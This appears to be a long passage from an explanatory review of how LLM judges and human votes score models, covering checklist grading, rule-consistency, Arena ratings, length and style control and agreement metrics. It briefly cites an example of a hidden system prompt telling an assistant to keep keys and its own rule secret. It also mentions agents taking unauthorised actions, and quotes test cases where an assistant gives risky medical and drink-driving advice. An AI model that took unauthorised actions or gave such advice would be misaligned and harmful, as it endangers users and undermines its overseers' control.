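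Judges also differ in what they get wrong. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. They used 2,458 single requirements with human labels. About two thirds concern research reports, and the rest concern records of coding sessions, which average 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements that the work meets and on those that it doesn't, so a judge that always says "met" scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding, at 89.4%. Trained annotators working alone averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, about the same as the best judges.

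Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared on average only 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding. This overlap is too low for a few impossible requirements to have caused most of the errors. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two were permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted near-misses, while Claude was strict. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge that is strict on one task will be strict on another.

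A judge's strictness matters for a comparison because it doesn't affect all models' scores equally. A permissive judge raises the score of a model whose answers are often nearly right, but has little effect on the score of a model whose answers either succeed or fail outright.

RubricEval, the test set by Pan and colleagues, concentrates on cases that are difficult for judges. It has 3,486 requirements from existing benchmarks, paired with real answers from open-weight models. Four judges first marked each whole checklist, and the team dropped every requirement all four agreed on. The judges then marked the disputed requirements again, one at a time and with reasons. If they now agreed, the requirement went into the easy set (2,034 items). If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If those two agreed, the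 requirement went into the hard set (1,452 items).

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set, where guessing would score 50%. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% and o3 came first with 84.8%. The hard set consists of disputed cases, so these scores greatly understate how well the judges do on an ordinary checklist. o3's first place means little because o3 helped set the labels. Two people who checked 160 labels agreed with 85% of them, so differences among the top judges may partly reflect noise in the labels.

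In the team's other experiment, which is easier to interpret, three judges marked the same answers from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on CFBench. When each judge marked the whole checklist at once without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the requirements as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. When the judges marked one requirement at a time and gave reasons, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. Scores from papers that used different judges are therefore hardly comparable, even for the same benchmark and metric.

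Rerunning the same judge also changes the result, though by less. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) report that ComplexBench scores for the same answers vary by up to 2% between runs of the same judge, and by 2–4% between the English and Chinese versions of the prompts. Taking the majority vote of several runs reduces the variation between runs. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from the first three to five votes, because further votes can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

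### One rule or the whole rulebook

Marking a whole checklist at once takes fewer model calls than marking each item separately, but it can change the verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using a version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* simplified to 57 short rules such as "Do not lie" and "Be warm". Six model judges judged whether each response in 500 exchanges between a user and an assistant broke the rulebook as a whole and, in separate calls, whether it broke each rule.

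In one exchange, a tired parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and wants no lecture about consulting doctors. The assistant gives doses and says that in the parent's place it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it saw all 57 rules, including that one. In another case, from the project page of Liao and colleagues, the assistant urges a user who feels "a bit buzzed" to drive instead of a drunker friend. GPT-OSS-120B called this a violation when it saw only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but with the full rulebook it called the advice safe.

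Breaking any rule breaks the rulebook. If "yes, a violation" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, a consistent judge should therefore satisfy

verdict on the rulebook = the highest of its verdicts on the single rules

With two rules, the judges broke this equation in roughly 10–30% of exchanges. With all 57, they broke it in 40–80%.

When the judges had to list a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list, so the change was in how they judged individual rules, not in how they combined the verdicts. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when judged with the full rulebook than when judged alone, and nearly all of these changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as being concise, but the judges also became more lenient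 on rules that the *Model Spec* places at its highest level, including the one about preventing imminent real-world harm.

Part of the growth with rulebook size could come from false alarms in the separate calls. If a judge wrongly reported a violation of each rule 2% of the time, independently, then after 57 calls it would have reported at least one violation in 68% of responses that broke no rules. The *Model Spec* has no answer key, so the inconsistency rate can't show which verdict was wrong. A judge that sees only "Be curious" may well fault a short factual reply that it would accept if it saw the full rulebook. In the melatonin and driving cases, though, the single-rule verdict looks better.

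Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Forcing the judge to give a verdict on every rule first | Less inconsistency for three judges, more for two |
| Training the judge to match its own verdicts on single rules | Inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5% for Gemma 4 31B |
| Rewriting the rulebook to remove ambiguity | Two revised versions fixed 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges and spoiled 4.0% |

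The training rewarded Gemma when its overall verdict agreed with what its earlier verdicts on single rules implied. The training changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts but only 3.7% of those on single rules, so the agreement did not come from judging each rule more leniently. But if Gemma misread a rule in isolation, the training carries that misreading into the overall verdict, so the verdicts can be consistent without being correct.

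For the third remedy, Gemma played two opposing roles, proposing revisions and searching for exchanges that the current wording left unclear. Both revised rulebooks added explicit priorities and exemptions. But stating priorities doesn't always help. When the team restored OpenAI's own ranking of the rules, three judges became more consistent, two became less consistent, and one did not change significantly.

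Checklists with reference labels better show which method is more accurate. On a sample from RubricEval, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% when it marked one requirement at a time and 70.4% when it marked the whole checklist, giving reasons both times. That comparison favours separate marking, because RubricEval includes only requirements that judges had disagreed about while marking the whole list. Peng and colleagues did not select their cases that way, and their results varied by task. On coding sessions, every judge they tested was less accurate with four or five requirements per call, often by more than ten points. On research reports, accuracy changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others. Separate marking is therefore safer when the evidence is long and scattered, but otherwise may not be worth the extra cost.

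### System prompts and earlier turns

When a system prompt says to answer only in English and the user asks for French, the checklist writer must choose which instruction to require. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an English answer that meets every other requirement passes if the checklist includes "Is the answer in English?" and fails if it instead includes "Is the answer in French?" AdvancedIF uses this scoring with checklists written by human experts, so a model's result in a conflict depends on which instruction the expert made a requirement.

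The alternative is to give the judge the ranking and let it settle the conflict. Liao and colleagues did this in their test with OpenAI's ranking, and told the judge not to count a rule as violated if a higher-ranked instruction overrides it. This saves writing a separate checklist for every conflict, but it adds a step that the judge can get wrong.

Either way, the score measures agreement with one particular ranking. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test suite for the *Model Spec*, which includes the company's rules for conflicting instructions. A model from a company with different rules could lose marks on such a test for doing what its maker intended.

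An example from Peng and colleagues shows how hard these cases are to mark. A hidden system prompt forbids the assistant to reveal secret keys or to mention that rule. The user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses, saying that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The requirement was to avoid quoting or paraphrasing the system prompt. The judge passed the answer because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the answer should have failed because the assistant had disclosed the rule.

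For conversations with several turns, He and colleagues collected checklists only for the last turn. Their score therefore shows whether a model still follows earlier instructions at the end, but not whether it would have followed them throughout. *StructFlowBench* (2025) criticizes a different shortcut, cutting one complex instruction into pieces and presenting them as a dialogue. Real users have a goal and adapt their requests to the answers they get, which a list of pieces doesn't capture.

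Checklist length also complicates comparisons between settings. Pan and colleagues count about 9.8 requirements per system-prompt case in AdvancedIF, 6.1 per multi-turn case, and 7.5 per single-message case in their sample. GPT-5 scored 87% on single messages, which corresponds to meeting each requirement about 98% of the time if failures are independent. At that rate it would score about 83% on system prompts and 89% on multi-turn cases, but it scored 73% and 74%. Longer checklists therefore explain perhaps 4 of the 14 points it lost on system prompts compared with single messages, and none of the loss on multi-turn cases, which seem to be harder for some other reason. SysBench, another system-prompt benchmark, has only about 2.5 requirements per prompt, so the same model should get a much higher all-or-nothing score on it.

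Experts write most of these checklists by hand. For InFoBench, one expert wrote each instruction with its questions, and a second had to agree that they were clear. Relying on experts limits the size of a benchmark and doesn't remove every bad question. Peng and colleagues started from requirements that people had already validated, and still dropped about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including a type that required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date.

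Models can write far more checklists than people can. Goldstein and colleagues used this approach to generate more than 34,000 training tasks, each with its own requirements. But a model may also write trivial or contradictory requirements. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, screens for these by trying each constraint with 100 tasks. It keeps a constraint only if every judge finds it satisfiable, non-trivial and not subjective in at least 70 of them. This screening should make the marks more reliable, but it also removes some of the requirements on tone and style that made a judge necessary.

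## Pairwise comparisons, human votes and win rates

Many evaluations have the judge compare two answers instead of marking one, because comparing is often easier. For example, a judge may find it hard to decide whether a letter of apology sounds sorry enough to earn a "yes" on a checklist, but easy to say which of two letters sounds sorrier.

In MT-Bench, from 2023, a model judge still scores one answer at a time, from 1 to 10. The judge reads a conversation with two requests, the second following up on the first. Each new model needs only its own scores, so adding one takes few judge calls. But Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that absolute scores separate similar models less well than comparisons do, and change more when the judge or its prompt changes.

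AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with a fixed baseline model. In AlpacaEval, the tested model and the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). Arena-Hard uses a similar method with harder, more technical prompts. It had 500 prompts at first, and version 2.0 has 750, including 250 for creative writing.

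Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, compares many models with one another using votes from the public. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and the first Arena-Hard date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers still use AlpacaEval to compare training methods, as the IFBench team did, but the leading models of late 2026 would presumably beat its baseline on nearly every prompt. Giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt has also scored highly on some of these automatic benchmarks. The Arena is still in use, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models in the text ranking through October 2026. Arena also launched an "Alignment Index" that month, but the index covers failures such as unauthorised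 actions by agents, a different sense of "alignment" from the one used here.

### From votes to scores

Ranking models by their share of votes won would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength aᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(aᵢ) + exp(aⱼ))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so one strength can be set to zero.

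Suppose that each pair of three models gets 100 votes. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 70 times. The best-fitting strengths are 0.99 for A, 0.71 for B and 0 for C:

| Pair | Actual votes | Predicted by the fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 57% |
| B over C | 70% | 67% |
| A over C | 70% | 73% |

The predictions don't match the votes exactly because the model requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B with odds of 60 to 40 and B beats C with odds of 70 to 30, A should beat C with odds of 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time. In the votes, A beats C 70% of the time, so the fit can only approximate the three results.

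The Arena multiplies the strengths by about 174 and adds a constant, which puts A 49 points ahead of B. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), a 100-point lead on this scale means the higher-rated model should win 64% of votes. A tie counts as half a win for each model (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, 2025).

Bradley-Terry simplifies by giving each model a single strength. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the ranking, but someone deciding whether to upgrade from one version to the next can expect a somewhat clearer preference than the scores suggest.

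The differences at the top of the ranking are tiny. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary for early September, lists Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points (±5) and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 (±4). A two-point lead means the first model should win about 50.3% of votes between the two. The top ten models are within about 15 points of each other, so the leader should win only about 52% of votes against the tenth.

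Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a true win rate of 55% takes 617 decisive comparisons. By the same calculation, detecting 50.3% would take nearly 190,000 votes between the two models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* shows that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest. IT之家 sensibly treats models within the margin of error as tied.

### How a fixed baseline can change the order

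If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, any baseline would do, because a stronger model would have a higher win rate against every opponent. This depends on preferences being transitive, which means that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 55% of the time:

| Win rate of | Baseline A | Baseline B | Baseline C |
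|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| Model B | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Model C | 55% | 45% | 50% |

With baseline A, the models rank C, A, B from best to worst. With baseline B they rank A, B, C, and with baseline C they rank B, C, A, so the choice of baseline determines which model comes first. A Bradley-Terry fit to all three pairs would give the models equal strengths, which is a fairer summary.

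*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for non-transitive verdicts in AlpacaEval, where a judge prefers model A to B and B to C, but C to A. For four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of the instructions, most often when all three models were about equally good. The rate was 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge. These verdicts were partly caused by order effects, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

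The cycles disappeared when the results were averaged over all the instructions, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of the time against the other. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o 68%. The two models therefore tie when either is the baseline, but GPT-4 Turbo leads by four percentage points when Claude 3 Opus is.

When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. This test is strict because a model that climbs three places also moves the three it passes. Comparing every model with every other raised Kendall's correlation with the Arena from 0.82 to 0.86, using length-controlled scores, which means that four more of the 190 pairs were in the same order as in the Arena. The improvement is small for the number of extra comparisons, but they found that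 matching each new model with about five well-chosen opponents worked almost as well.

Even without cycles, a baseline can also be uninformative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 baselines on Arena-Hard v2.0. The strongest, o3, beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the others compare. Mid-strength models were the best baselines, but benchmark designers have often chosen very strong or very weak ones.

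The choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, the best baseline gave a Kendall correlation with the Arena's ranking that was 0.18 to 0.31 higher than the worst baseline did. When the five judges compared every pair of models, the correlations for the best and worst judges differed by 0.18.

But a better baseline can remove only a little of the disagreement between the benchmark and human voters. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average Kendall correlation with the Arena was 0.48 for a single baseline, and comparing all pairs of models raised it only to 0.495. A correlation of 0.48 means that the benchmark and the voters ordered about 74% of pairs of models the same way, where guessing would get 50%. Most of the disagreement must come from the judge, the prompts or the voters.

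### Length control and style control

People and model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can gain votes by writing more. AlpacaEval and the Arena correct for this with a regression, a formula fitted to past verdicts that estimates how much each factor contributed.

For AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues model the log-odds that model m beats the baseline b on instruction x as

(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

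Here θ is a model's general strength, φ is the effect of length for this pair of models, γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects each model. The tanh levels off, so an answer three times too long gains little more than one twice too long. After fitting the formula, they set only the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over the instructions.

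The length-adjusted win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It is a prediction about hypothetical answers that the judge never read, but it removes much of the benefit of writing more. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise to 64.3% when it was prompted to be detailed. The adjusted range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, up 20 places.

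A developer could exploit this correction by cutting answers to a few characters wherever the model does badly. Because the failures would then coincide with short answers, the regression would attribute them to length and discount them. In one test, this trick raised a score from 3.7 to 25.9. With a penalty on large values of φ, the score still rose to 12.2.

The Arena's version adds four style features to the Bradley-Terry model: length, headers, bold text and lists. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that then ran the Arena measures each one as

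(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

and then puts the four on a common scale. A difference of 20 tokens is therefore large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but negligible between 500 and 520. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and the other three were at most 0.031. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation on this measure, it should win about 56% of the time. This is worth about 43 points on the Arena's scale, nearly three times the spread of the top ten in September 2026.

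Style control adjusts the scores to predict how people would vote if the two answers did not differ in four style features. In 2024, this adjustment moved Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Style control has been the default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*.

One objection to this adjustment is that length and format can be part of quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression can't separate these effects, so its estimate of the effect of length may include some of the explanation's value. The AlpacaEval results fit this concern. Even after the adjustment, the concise version of GPT-4 Turbo scored eight points below the normal one, perhaps because it left out useful information.

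The raw ranking is useful to someone who will read the answers as the model writes them, at least if they share the voters' tastes. A developer who will specify the length and format in a system prompt can learn more from the style-adjusted ranking, although neither ranking shows whether the model will obey that prompt. If the same model leads both rankings, the choice between them doesn't matter.

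### People as judges

The Arena's voters are visitors to the site who write their own prompts, so the ranking reflects their interests as well as their tastes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the platform identifies voters only by network address, so little is known about their expertise.

Voters can easily judge tone, clarity and whether an answer addresses their question. Checking a legal citation or a proof takes much longer, and few unpaid voters are likely to do it. *BigCodeArena* (2025) makes checking easier by letting voters run the code that the models write. A community arena for Basque, described in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), collects separate preferences on content and on language, which helps because a model may give the right answer in poor Basque.

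In a 2024 check by the Arena's founders, experts agreed with the voters almost as often (72% to 83% of cases) as they agreed with each other (79% to 90%). But the check compared GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models, so agreement is probably lower for closely matched models at the top of the ranking.

Voters' standards also change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, between models that had not changed. In 14 model pairs that appeared often in both years, "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The rise remained after they controlled for prompt language, content and difficulty. Better models had probably raised people's expectations.

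In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This is a good argument for comparisons. A company that tracks how many users call an answer bad could conclude that its model had become worse when only the users had changed. If it had users compare two models instead, they would probably still favor the same one.

The Arena also changes how it collects and counts votes. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons, and since May it has counted the votes from them. According to Arena, these comparisons involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding and instruction following. The votes also showed two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. The Arena now corrects for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model, as it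 does for style. The new prompts could still change a model's ranking even if the model stays the same. Developers who test private versions on the site can also choose the one that voters like best.

Even a careful vote measures preference more than compliance with the instructions. Suppose someone asks for a summary in under 100 words and gets a dull one of 96 words and a lively one of 130. The voter may sincerely prefer the lively one, and may not have counted the words. If both summaries are too long, one of them can still win. The vote also doesn't record the voter's reason, so nobody can tell afterwards how much the word limit mattered.

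The Arena's ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, includes a measure that is closer to compliance, a "steerability" score based on users' corrections. At first the score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that was right the first time got no credit. Since September 2026 it has counted every turn that can be judged. The Arena made the change because the newest models needed fewer corrections, which the old score did not show.

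### How well automatic benchmarks predict the votes

Human votes take time to collect, so developers want an automatic benchmark that predicts them. Liu and colleagues compared 23 models' results on several such benchmarks with the style-controlled Arena ranking of April 2025. They also averaged each model's rank on each benchmark with its rank on IFEval. The figures are Spearman correlations with the Arena:

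| Benchmark | Alone | Averaged with IFEval (loose) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose checking | 0.919 | – |
| GPT-4o as judge on Arena-Hard prompts | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude's labels | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.936 |
| IFEval, strict checking | 0.880 | 0.911 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's labels | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.900 |
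| HelpSteer3 | 0.813 | 0.904 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.761 | 0.891 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |

MixEval consists of short-answer and multiple-choice questions that resemble real queries. Liu and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, to test the models as judges.

In a 2025 comparison by Xu and colleagues, all the alignment benchmarks correlated less with the Arena than when they were released. The correlation for length-controlled AlpacaEval was 0.95, compared with the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues reported in 2024 for a different set of models. Length control had originally raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, but in the 2025 comparison it slightly lowered the correlation unless AlpacaEval was combined with IFEval.

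Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder to rank. Developers may also have learned to do well on AlpacaEval in ways that voters don't reward. In 2024, the models that lost most from length control were open-weight models trained on preferences, which fits that explanation. Either way, a benchmark's correlation at release is weak evidence of how well it will rank later models.

IFEval did best alone, which is surprising because it checks only things like word counts and commas. Models that follow such constraints well are evidently also good at most of what voters want, at least across a wide range of models.

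### Ranking models by how well they judge

AlignEval, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, scores a model on how well it judges answers, not on the answers it writes. It has 2,671 pairs of answers to Arena-Hard prompts, and GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the better answer in each pair. The tested model picks the better answer in each pair, and its score is its agreement with the labels. Testing a new model therefore requires no judge, whereas Arena-Hard costs about $20 per model in judging fees.

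The method assumes that models that judge answers well also write good ones. The first test of this ranked 15 models both by GPT-4o's judgements of their answers and by how well their own judgements agreed with GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard prompts and 0.84 on AlpacaEval prompts when the test excluded pairs on which GPT-4o's preference changed with the order of the answers. These were more than half of all pairs, and including them lowered the correlations to 0.79 and 0.74. The correlations were also generally lower when a weaker model replaced GPT-4o.

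The headline correlation of about 0.94 with human votes comes from combining AlignEval with IFEval. IFEval alone reached 0.919, so AlignEval added less than 0.03, and adding Arena-Hard instead gave the same 0.946. Against the Arena ranking without style control, IFEval with AlignEval reached about 0.92, while IFEval with Arena-Hard reached 0.95. AlignEval is an inexpensive substitute for Arena-Hard, but the 0.94 correlation is weak evidence for the assumption about judging.

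Some models don't fit the assumption. Llama 3 8B was the worst of the 23 judges, with a score of 6.4 on GPT-4o's labels, yet voters ranked it above Tülu 2 70B, which scored 25.5. Qwen 2.5 72B was the third-best judge on both sets of labels, but voters ranked it tenth. For some models, the rank as a judge also depends heavily on the source of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked tenth on GPT-4o's labels and first on Claude's.

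Among the Arena's top ten models, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.5 for IFEval combined with GPT-4o's labels and 0.6 for IFEval combined with Claude's, compared with 0.4 for IFEval alone. Ten models are too few to be sure of the improvement.

Human labels would avoid the dependence on one company's model, but HelpSteer3, which uses them, predicted the votes less well than AlignEval did. Liu and colleagues think HelpSteer3's prompts are less carefully chosen. The choice of test set probably matters for any ranking of this kind. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models as judges on four sets of human labels and found that the results were not always consistent across the sets.

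The simplest explanation for the overall correlation is that more capable models are better at most things, including judging and writing. If so, the correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically to judge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such training could raise a model's AlignEval score without improving its answers much. Developers who haven't trained their model to judge can use AlignEval as an inexpensive check on progress, but someone choosing between two leading models is better off looking at the models' answers.

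## Testing a judge: agreement, consistency and bias

An evaluator needs to test separately whether a judge agrees with people, whether it gives the same verdict when a question is repeated, and whether its verdicts depend on things that should not matter, such as the order or length of the answers. For example, a judge that always picks the answer shown first is perfectly consistent when a question is repeated, but it is useless because its verdicts don't depend on what the answers say.

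A judge can have high agreement with people and still be biased. Suppose that two models are equally good, each giving the better answer to 50 of 100 prompts, and that one of them always writes more. If a judge picks the better answer on 85 prompts and all 15 of its mistakes favour the longer answer, the wordier model wins by 65 to 35. If the mistakes had been split evenly between the models, the result would have been about 50 to 50, with the same 85% agreement. Only near-perfect agreement would rule out such a bias, and people don't reach that level even with one another on open-ended answers.

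### Agreement with people

IF-RewardBench tests agreement specifically on instruction-following. Wen and colleagues collected 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models, and human annotators marked whether each answer met each constraint, except where a program could decide. All the answers to one instruction come from the same model, so a judge can't do well just by recognising the stronger model's style. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. Annotators then reviewed the resulting pairs and kept 71%. They dropped, for example, pairs in which both answers broke a constraint but the supposedly worse answer broke it less badly.

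The judge marks each constraint, and the share it marks as met gives each answer a score. Kendall's correlation compares the resulting ranking with the human one. For comparison, Wen and colleagues had other people, who had not labelled those answers, do the same task. The best judges in the table date from late 2025:

| Judge | F1, constraints followed | F1, constraints broken | Kendall's correlation |
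|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 (open-weight) | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

Every judge tested both ways did better with the checklist than when comparing whole answers without it. Without the checklist, Gemini-3-Flash's correlation fell from 0.572 to 0.513, and GLM-4.6's from 0.422 to 0.270. Reward models scored at most 0.133. Ranking was also harder when the answers came from stronger models, so the correlations would probably be lower for answers from the leading models of late 2026.

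Accuracy would make all these judges look better than they are. Annotators counted 74.6% of the constraints as followed, so a judge that answers "followed" every time, without reading anything, is right 74.6% of the time. Its chance agreement with the annotators is 1 × 0.746 + 0 × 0.254, which is also 0.746, and therefore

kappa = (0.746 − 0.746) / (1 − 0.746) = 0

The F1 score for followed constraints can mislead in the same way. A judge that marks every constraint as followed, without reading the answers, finds all the followed constraints and is right in 74.6% of its verdicts, for an F1 of about 0.85. Its F1 for broken constraints is zero because it never reports any. Llama 3.3 70B, which did read the answers, scored 0.845 on followed constraints. The comparison is approximate because Wen and colleagues averaged F1 over the instructions, but it shows that a high F1 on followed constraints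 is little evidence that a judge is good.

The base rate matters just as much with newer judges. In *Remembered as Brief*, a November 2026 study of how stored user preferences affect answers, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash judged the same answers. They agreed 82% of the time on whether a critical item was present and 81% on disclosure, but kappa was 0.63 for the first label and 0.25 for the second. These values imply chance agreement of about 51% on the first label and 75% on the second.

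### Why judges miss violations

The two F1 columns differ partly because the same number of errors lowers the score of the rarer label more, and partly because the judges miss many violations. If we treat the averages in the table as pooled figures, we can estimate that people missed about a third of the broken constraints, Gemini-3-Pro about 40% and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 60%, while all three wrongly rejected only around 5% of the followed ones. By this rough estimate, good and mediocre judges differ almost entirely in how many violations they catch.

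One likely reason is that a judge can often confirm compliance from a single passage, while finding a violation may require checking every sentence. A judge that is unsure will also usually be right if it guesses "followed". The judges did best on constraints about numbers and format, and worst on those about style and situation, where they also fell furthest behind people.

Judges are not lenient on every task, as the errors on single requirements in the checklist studies showed. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of long legal research tasks, judges from the Claude and Gemini families wrongly rejected work more than three times as often as they wrongly accepted it. GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced, at 1.3 wrong rejections for each wrong acceptance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa than GPT-5.4 (0.726 against 0.715), but the team chose GPT-5.4 as the judge because one-sided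 errors accumulate under all-or-nothing scoring. Two judges with the same kappa can therefore shift models' scores differently.

### Raw agreement, kappa and ties

The largest comparison of judges is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). It tested 21 models released between April 2024 and March 2026, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and collected about 541,000 judgments. In one test, the models judged 2,391 pairs of answers to MT-Bench prompts that human experts had already compared. The judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement.

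Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 84.9%. With chance agreement of one third, the figure they give for MT-Bench, kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.77, but the published value is 0.51. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so most of the gap probably comes from judges picking a winner in those pairs.

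Other evidence supports this explanation. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, most human labels on safety and truthfulness were ties. Always guessing the most common label was right 66.0% of the time, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with 68.8%. On safety in Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models were right only 6% of the time because they almost always chose a winner instead of a tie. When a judge chooses a winner between equally good answers, the choice must depend on something other than quality.

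The choice of judge also depends on whether an evaluator uses raw agreement or kappa. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked sixth of the 21 judges by raw agreement and thirteenth by kappa. Changing the benchmark has an even larger effect. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labelled for correctness rather than preference. This is a fall of 15 places, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14.

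These falls in rank exaggerate the change somewhat, because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are close together. Llama, ranked fifth there, and Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked fifteenth, differ by only 0.03 in kappa, but on JudgeBench Haiku leads Llama by 0.65 to 0.28. A judge that predicts well which answer people like may still be bad at telling which one is correct.

Norman and colleagues switched off or minimised reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so their results may understate what those models can do. On IF-RewardBench, turning off reasoning lowered GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.284.

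### Judges of late 2026

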